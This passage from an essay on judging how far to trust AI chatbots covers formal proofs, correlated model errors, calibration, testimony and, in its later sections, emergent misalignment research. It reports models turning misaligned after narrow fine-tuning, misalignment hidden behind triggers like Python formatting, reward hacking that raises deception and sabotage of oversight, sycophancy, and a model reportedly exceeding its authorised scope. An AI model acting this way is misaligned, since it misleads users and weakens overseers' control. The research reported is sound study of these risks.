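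Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and frequent critic of hype in his field, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes this form unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory, and he says that OpenAI has not done so. This is one critic's reading, and the committee was more favourable. Running the code again couldn't settle the dispute, because Woit's objection is that the theorem is weaker than the one people will think OpenAI proved, not that the proof contains a logical mistake. Only someone who understands both the code and the prize problem can judge whether he is right.

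Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or whose ideas it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten other results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Lean proofs were evidence that the theorems were true, but not for the separate claim that nobody had made progress on a problem for a decade.

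### A checked theorem in an unchecked paper

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They asked a chatbot to turn this argument into Lean:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)², so the expression is never negative when x is at least −1.

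The conclusion is true but the factorisation is wrong. When x is 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which the chatbot used in the valid Lean proof it returned. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was fine.

They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. It published a paper together with Lean code. One lemma in the paper limits how rough the solution of an auxiliary equation can be, and requires control of four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code requires five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different series.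 Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. So there is strong evidence for the main theorem, and much weaker evidence for the paper's individual lemmas. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the equations can break down may not care about the lemmas, but one who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work needs to check it herself.

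The same paper argues that a faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and that this is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't tell us how often translations of real papers go wrong. The examples are better evidence that mistranslation is a practical worry. A chatbot helped identify one of the mismatches, but nobody has to trust the chatbot about it, because anyone can compare the two formulas.

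### Reruns, sources and fresh derivations

Most claims have no formal proof. Suppose the chatbot tells the planner that a proposed extension would bring the built-up share of a garden to 46%, which is under the local limit of 50%. She can redo the division in a spreadsheet. If she also gets 46%, the chatbot did the arithmetic correctly, but it may have left out the garage or measured the wrong plot, and her spreadsheet would repeat the mistake. To catch a missing garage, she would have to measure the buildings herself.

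Scientists face the same problem when an AI system analyses an experiment. Running its code on the same data tests whether it reported the output honestly. A new experiment costs far more, but it tests much more, including whether the original data were a fluke.

The planner can also open the regulation that the chatbot cites for the 50% limit. This will expose an invented citation at once, and usually a misquoted one, but it won't reveal a later amendment that the chatbot didn't mention. If the chatbot chose the document, the planner is still relying on the chatbot to have chosen the right one, so searching for exceptions without its help is worthwhile.

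An independent derivation is stronger evidence the less it takes from the original. The three withdrawn manuscripts weren't independent. Two used a construction from the third, so all three failed together. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said he was not surprised to see an error spread this way, according to Infobae. A reader who took the manuscripts as three pieces of evidence for the construction would have counted one argument three times.

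Experts can provide an independent check, but slowly. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought that at least five of its attempts were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had also been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI couldn't reliably tell a good proof from a bad one on its own, even though it had strong reasons to check carefully and could use the model to do so.

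### When another model agrees

Asking a second model takes much less work. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results in the release. The model's reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence that the result is false, because a model trained on papers that describe a problem as hopelessly open may reject any solution, right or wrong.

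Agreement between models can mislead too, because models make many of the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time.

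Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors, which suggests choosing a second model from a different company. But Kim and colleagues also found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different developers and architectures. A more accurate second model may therefore give a less independent opinion than a less accurate one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

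Some of this correlation may come from faulty benchmarks. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will look as if they made the same error. Accurate models will do this most often, so the correlation could be exaggerated most for the best models. Faulty benchmarks seem unlikely to explain all of the correlation, though, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

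Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence. Suppose the planner puts multiple-choice planning questions, each with three wrong options, to two models that each get 61% right. If the models' errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is 88% likely to be right. If instead the second model is wrong on 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is only 75% likely to be right. Adding a third and fourth similar model would help less than adding the second did.

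A second model is more useful if it has different information from the first. She could give it the text of the regulation and ask it to find anything that conflicts with the first model's answer. If the second model quotes a conflicting sentence, she can read it herself, and it no longer matters how similar the two models are.

### Asking again

Asking a model the same question twice is a good way to catch some errors, but it hardly helps with others. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A user who had asked more than once would have realised that it was guessing.

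Their explanation starts with how models learn. A model can learn a pattern such as spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they predict that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. When the model has no basis for an answer, it produces a plausible date, and may produce a different one next time.

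Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a test in 2024. They had a model answer the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated a wide spread of meanings as a sign that the model was making the answer up. The method is meant to catch arbitrary errors, not falsehoods that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

Those stable errors limit what repetition can achieve. The planner's chatbot repeated 70% of its false answers when she asked again. Suppose it has learned 60% of its false answers and always repeats them, and repeats each of the others a quarter of the time, which together gives the 70%. If she asks ten more times, changed answers will reveal nearly all the arbitrary errors, but the learned ones will remain. Even if the chatbot never changed a true answer, a perfectly stable answer would have at most a 72% chance of being true,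 however often she asked.

### Asking how sure it is

A model's stated confidence is easy to get, and it would be useful if the model were calibrated and expressed high confidence mainly in its right answers. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Most benchmarks score a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of earning a point by guessing averages 0.2 points if it guesses and gets none if it admits ignorance. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that always guess.

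They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The model with a 20% chance of being right then expects 0.2 − (0.8 × 3), or −2.2 points, if it answers, so it does better to say "I don't know". Answering improves its expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. The rule is mathematically sound, but it will change how models behave only if developers care about scores on tests that use it.

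Measurements from 2025 suggest that the reliability of a chatbot's confidence depends on the task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) compared people with several chatbots on predicting football games and Oscar winners, answering trivia and questions about university life, and identifying sketches. In many of these tasks, the chatbots judged their own performance about as well as people did. But Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards raised its estimate to about 14, whereas people usually lower their estimates after doing badly.

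*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports extreme overconfidence on a set of very hard academic questions. The models in the original results answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, and their calibration errors were all above 70%. However, the question-writers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and selecting a model's failures guarantees that its confidence will look bad. The result is still relevant to people who use AI at the limit of its abilities, since they are also likely to ask questions that it fails.

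Newer models may be better, and a user can find out for her own domain by recording the chatbot's stated confidence on claims she later checks and seeing how often the claims at each level are right. Suppose the planner finds that her chatbot states at least 90% confidence for 95% of its right answers and for 85% of its wrong ones. Confidence that high then raises the probability that an answer is right from 61% to just 64%. She would learn more from confidence below 90%, which would lower the probability to 34%.

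### If she can check it, why trust it?

An obvious objection is that these methods only work on claims the user can check, and she doesn't need to trust a claim she can fully check. Magnus made the related point that a reader who is going to consult better sources has little need for a chatbot.

The objection is right in the extreme case, where Lean has accepted a proof and a competent reader has confirmed what the theorem means. The model's track record is then irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. But the model was still useful, because it found the proof. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Mathematicians had been working on the problem for nearly 90 years.

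However, checking a claim isn't always easier than finding it. Each manuscript in the October release took about three hours of computing, and an expert may need weeks to referee one. Most practical checks are therefore partial, but they can provide some evidence even about a claim that would take too much work to settle.

Suppose the planner has 100 answers from the chatbot, of which 61 are right. Fully checking an answer takes an hour, while comparing it with the guide takes three minutes, so she can compare all 100 in five hours. About 62 will pass, and four of those will be wrong. If she relies only on the answers that pass, she cuts her errors from 39 to four in a twentieth of the time it would take to check every answer fully, but she also discards about three right answers.

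Whether four wrong answers out of 62 is good enough depends on how she will use the answers. That error rate may be fine for deciding which applicants to phone first, but she should spend the hour before she lets someone demolish a wall.

Mathematicians can use the same approach on manuscripts without Lean proofs. Townsend thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Readers would then at least have known where to start. Before deciding whether to spend a month on one of the other proofs, a mathematician can test its formula on small cases where she already knows the answer, which will often reveal a wrong sign in an afternoon.

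## Deciding what to judge about the system as a whole

The planner who keeps only the answers that match the official guide still relies on the chatbot for everything the guide leaves out. She is in much the same position as someone who takes another person's word, which philosophers call testimony. To deserve belief, a speaker must be competent, which means knowing the subject, and sincere, which means saying what they think is true.

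Competence varies by subject. A plumber may know a lot about pipes and nothing about wills, so a customer who catches him in a mistake about inheritance has little reason to doubt his advice on pipes. But if she discovers that he invented a fault in her boiler to charge her for the repair, she should doubt his advice on pipes too, although he knows as much about them as before. The best argument for judging an AI system as a whole is that dishonesty like his could affect its answers on every subject, including those where no one has found an error.

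Even dishonest people don't lie about everything. The plumber lied for money, and he may still be truthful when he recommends a restaurant. How much of what he says the customer should distrust depends on why he lied.

### Trusting testimony in general, or one speaker

Reductionists about testimony think a hearer needs positive reasons for believing a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides them into global and local camps. Global reductionists think the hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony is reliable in general. David Hume argued that experience supplies these reasons, because we have often compared reports with the facts and found that they match.

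According to Metanexus' book review *The Epistemology of Testimony*, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady replied that no argument of this kind can avoid relying on testimony. For example, someone checking how often people are right about their own dates of birth will look at birth certificates, which are also testimony. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory.

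Elizabeth Fricker defends local reductionism. On her view, as Michaelian (2010) describes it, the hearer has to establish that the particular speaker is trustworthy, not that testimony in general is. Fricker (1994) argued that hearers can generally get independent confirmation of a speaker's trustworthiness. If they couldn't, we could regularly learn from testimony only if we had a right to believe speakers without such confirmation. In her own summary, Fricker requires some empirical evidence, possibly quite broad, that the speaker is trustworthy about the topic in question.

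Global reductionism resembles a wholesale argument because it tries to justify belief in a huge and varied group of claims at once. Fricker, like defenders of retail arguments, denies that we need such a justification. But the evidence she asks for is about the speaker, so it is closer to the tenant's track record than to the text of the ordinance. Evidence of a speaker's competence has to be about the relevant topic, but evidence of insincerity can come from anywhere.

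Michaelian criticises Fricker in *In defence of gullibility*, using psychological research on how well people detect lies. He argues that hearers who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do no better than hearers who trust blindly. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. One could reply that the experiments mostly test judgments based on how a stranger behaves, whereas in ordinary life we also know something about a speaker's motives and reputation.

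That reply helps less with chatbots. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues share Magnus's worry that readers will mistake a fluent style for knowledge. A user who wants the kind of confirmation Fricker describes will have to get it from tests, because the chatbot's tone won't provide it.

### Whether a chatbot can be sincere

Many philosophers deny that sincerity applies to AI. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) describes a long-standing view that technologies can't testify because, unlike people, they have no moral character. He thinks we can't treat a chatbot as an instrument either, because theories of instruments cover reading signals, such as the needle of a fuel gauge, and not assessing statements. He proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for the beliefs we get from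 such systems.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because nobody produces it with the intention of communicating. We treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe, and can still learn from it, as we can learn where an Italian town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory also reports an argument by Bernard Williams that a speaker can assert something sincerely only if she could have chosen to be insincere. If a machine can't choose, it is wrong to call it either honest or a liar. Mallory limits his conclusion to the chatbots of the time, and he cites philosophers who would rather extend existing theories of language to cover machines.

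*Caveat Usor* takes a position between "trust sceptics", who think we can rely on machines but not trust them, and "trust enthusiasts", who think we should trust well-designed ones. The paper defines trusting an AI source in a domain as not questioning its output in that domain. It adds that such trust should come with vigilance, a readiness to resume questioning when signs of malfunction appear. Although this trust covers a single domain, the definition doesn't require the signs of malfunction to come from that domain.

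Heersmink and colleagues agree that chatbot output only looks like testimony. On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its tasks and signals what it is and isn't competent at. Such signaling could partly substitute for sincerity, and a developer could build it into a system whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions.

The dispute matters for deciding whether to blame a chatbot, but a user choosing a unit of assessment can set it aside. She needs to know whether a single cause could produce false answers in many domains, even to questions the system can answer correctly. She can test for this without a theory of sincerity. Suppose she asks about a planning rule and gets the right answer, then asks again in a new session, mentions that she hopes for a different answer, and gets the one she hoped for. If this keeps happening, a lack of information doesn't explain the false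 answers. In what follows, a system is dishonest if it gives false answers to questions it answers correctly under other conditions. None of these philosophers defines the word this way, and the definition implies nothing about what the system intends.

### Narrow training that spreads

The best evidence that such causes exist is emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported and named in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model further training) on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that its answers included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and false statements of fact, none of which had been in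 the training examples.

Most of the model's answers were not misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards because the results were interesting. The fairer figure is 6%, the rate on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Two control experiments help identify the cause. In one, the training examples paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was just as insecure, but the users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so neither extra training on code nor insecure code was enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant, since giving flawed code to someone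 who asked for it isn't a sign of malice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. They trained models on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All eight sets produced misalignment on unrelated questions, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

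Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened each one. The feature with the most control over misalignment was one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the models they had trained on bad data. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the bad data, which makes it a good candidate for a shared cause.

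Others have reproduced the basic effect. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that four models gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time.

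Researchers deliberately trained the models in these experiments to do harm, so we can't infer from the results how often ordinary development has the same effect. A more realistic starting point is reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. Researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, and *some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* describes an independent reproduction with openly available models and tools. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. A rise in deception matters even to a user who only wants true answers and might not care whether her chatbot has alarming political opinions.

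### Faults that stay in some contexts

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. Those two models were very large, with over 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill, so they call it an avoidable result of overtraining. Developers can use this finding, but users can't see when a developer stopped training, and the leading chatbots are also large models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that stopping early removed the misalignment in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed its expression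 in another.

The effect also depends on what else is in the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that of six models trained on bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but mainly because the good and bad answers differed in length. When misalignment does spread, it spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some evaluation questions drew far more harmful answers than others, and that the model's internal response to the questions before the bad training partly predicted which ones would.

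Dubiński and colleagues found the most worrying limit on the effect. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which, all for fish or seafood, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. Its replies were harmless when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

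They then trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers to the same questions as Python strings. Further training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed misalignment, but after 10,000 of them Dubiński and colleagues still found it in 0.41% of answers in the Python format, which is low but about ten times the rate on standard questions.

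These faults don't follow subject boundaries. The Python format brought out misaligned answers to questions that weren't about programming. A tester who asked questions only in the ordinary way could have missed the problem, whether they judged the model separately on medicine, law and history or as a whole. If the buildings department's software puts each question into a template before sending it to the chatbot, the department should test the chatbot with that template.

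Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also limited to some contexts. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user said they liked it, and less favourably when the user said they didn't. This can happen in any subject, but only if the user reveals an opinion. The planner can avoid much of it by asking what the rule is before saying what she hopes it is.

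Finding that a system is dishonest in one context is some evidence that it is dishonest in others, and how strong that evidence is depends on what caused the dishonesty. A clean record in one context is weaker evidence of honesty elsewhere, because whatever triggers the dishonesty may have been absent.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has a hidden flaw. If it does, only 50% of its claims that the user can't check are right. Otherwise 97% of them are. If she relies on 100 of these claims, the expected number of errors is:

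(0.95 × 3) + (0.05 × 50) = 5.35

But she should expect about three errors if the system is sound and about 50 if it has the flaw, rather than about five.

A system with no hidden flaw, in which each claim independently has a 5.35% chance of being wrong, would have the same expected number of errors, but almost everything else would be different. The last two rows of this table give the standard deviation of the error rate, which measures how far the rate typically falls from its average.

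| | Separate errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 100 claims | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| Chance of 20 or more errors in 100 claims | Under one in a million | 5% |
| Spread of the error rate over 100 claims | 2.3 points | 10.4 points |
| Spread of the error rate over 10,000 claims | 0.2 points | 10.2 points |

Independent errors average out over a large number of claims, but errors from a shared flaw don't, because they all depend on whether the system has that flaw. Someone who relies on 10,000 claims will get about 300 errors if the system doesn't have the flaw and about 5,000 if it does.

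If every error does the same harm, this makes no difference to a decision, and the user can treat each claim as 94.65% likely to be true. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. A department can withdraw five mistaken permits with apologies, but 50 might halt building work across a town and lead to lawsuits the department can't afford.

She could reduce the danger by giving half the claims to a second system, if that system also has a 5% chance of a flaw, independent of the first system's. Expected errors would still be 5.35, but the chance of about 50 errors would fall from one in 20 to one in 400. But there would be a nearly 10% chance that exactly one system has the flaw, which would mean about 26 errors. The two systems' flaws are also unlikely to be completely independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

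If the flaw doesn't affect the claims she can check, she can't use her record on them to learn whether the system has it. She can learn far more from a claim that she can't check but somebody later settles. If one such claim turns out wrong, then by Bayes's theorem the probability of the flaw rises from 5% to 47%, and her confidence in every other claim she can't check should fall from about 95% to 75%. If ten turn out right, the probability of the flaw falls below 0.01%.

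This is the strongest reason to keep a record on the whole system. Suppose the planner finds the wrong claim, and her colleague, who uses the same chatbot for fire safety, keeps a separate record. Unless they share what they find, the colleague will continue to believe the chatbot's fire-safety claims with 95% confidence when 75% would be right.

However, these figures assume that the planner can't tell why the claim was wrong. If the council changed the rule last week, the error has an obvious local explanation and is hardly any evidence of a general flaw. If the chatbot opened the right regulation and reported the opposite of what it says, the error is much stronger evidence of one. The planner therefore has reason to record the likely cause of an error as well as its subject.

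The 5% is invented, and a real user would struggle to estimate the true figure. She can estimate a chatbot's accuracy on permits from 100 permit questions, but to estimate how often chatbots have hidden flaws, she would need a large, fair sample of chatbots whose flaws had been discovered. This is the base-rate problem that Magnus and Callender found in the realism debate. A developer's tests provide some evidence, but her estimate for the system as a whole will be rougher than her estimate for any single domain.

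### Decisions that cover the whole system

A user can believe a chatbot about spreadsheets and not about boundaries, but some decisions apply to everything a system does. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, linked the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. High scores in medicine or law wouldn't have resolved that concern, because a model can exceed its authority during almost any task.

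Developers can divide some release decisions, for instance by blocking requests about a dangerous subject or giving access only to selected customers. But blocking works only if they can recognise when a fault would do harm, and a fault that appears whenever an answer has a certain format is hard to block by subject. An organisation faces a similar decision when it gives an AI agent access to its email, since the agent can then read and send messages about anything. Limiting the agent to a narrow use leaves the organisation with less to judge in that one decision.

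A developer can decide whether to release a model without reducing the evidence to a single score. The developer can collect separate evidence for each domain and each kind of behaviour, then refuse to release a model that fails badly on any of them. Similarly, a fire inspector issues one certificate for a whole building but checks each exit separately, and won't approve a building with a locked exit even if the other nine are good. The average in a capability index isn't suitable for this purpose because good results in some areas can offset a bad failure in another.

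A rule like the inspector's can reject a sound model when there are many tests. If a developer runs 200, and each has a 1% chance of failing a sound model, a sound model will fail at least one of them 87% of the time. The developer should repeat a failed test with new questions before drawing a conclusion, but should not keep repeating it until the model happens to pass.

A judgement about a whole system applies only to the version that was judged. An update therefore weakens that judgement as well as the system's track record in each domain. An announcement that only the coding has changed isn't enough reason to keep relying on the track record for medical questions, because Betley and colleagues trained their model only on code and its medical advice changed.

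The old records are still useful, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A user could count 100 old checks as 20 and add new ones, as in partial pooling. She could also keep 20 questions that cover several domains and formats and ask them again after each update. A version that is right 97% of the time will get fewer than 17 of them right in only about 0.3% of trials, and a version that is right half the time will get 17 or more right in about 0.1%. So 20 questions are enough to reveal a large change if they include the conditions in which it appears.

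### Whether people can keep their trust separate

Advice to trust a system on one subject and not another is useful only if people can follow it. The relevant property of their trust is what John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), called specificity. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each part of a machine according to what that part can do, while someone whose trust has low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole machine. Trust has high temporal specificity if it quickly follows changes in what the machine can do, as it would need to after an update.

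David Keller and Stephen Rice tested functional specificity in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010). Participants in a simulated flight had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching several gauges. Automated aids helped with the gauges, and some were perfectly reliable while others made mistakes. If trust is component-specific, people should rely more on the perfect aids, but participants treated a perfect aid much as they treated the unreliable ones. This result supported system-wide trust, in which a bad aid reduces people's reliance on a good one.

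Letting one aid's errors lower trust in another was a mistake in the experiment, because the aids' errors were unrelated. The participants were also busy with a demanding task, and someone with time to consider a chatbot's answer might do better. With a single AI system, though, some generalizing is justified, because its errors may share a cause. Evidence of dishonesty should lower a user's trust in all the system's claims, while evidence of ignorance should lower it only for claims on related topics. Keller and Rice's experiment doesn't show whether people can make this distinction, because the aids differed only in reliability.

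More recent work suggests that people spread distrust too widely. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, reports 13 studies of AI in public services. Learning of one AI system's mistake lowered people's expectations of a different AI system more than learning of one official's mistake lowered their expectations of another official. People were generalising across separate systems, which goes further than judging a single system as a whole.

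In a field experiment by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, parents used a chatbot that gave advice on raising children. Among equally unhelpful answers, those less like what a person might have said reduced parents' trust and later use of the chatbot more. Parents apparently reacted to how odd a mistake looked, which is a poor guide to how widely its cause affects other answers. A flaw that affects every kind of question may produce falsehoods that sound more plausible than the odd answers caused by a quirk affecting only one kind.

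The buildings department could help its staff make this distinction by explaining the chatbot's mistakes when it reports them. If it says only that the chatbot got a boundary wrong, staff may stop using the chatbot for spreadsheets as well. If the department adds that the chatbot was working from an old map, they know to doubt its other answers about boundaries. If the department says instead that the chatbot misreported the current map, they have a reason to check the spreadsheets too.
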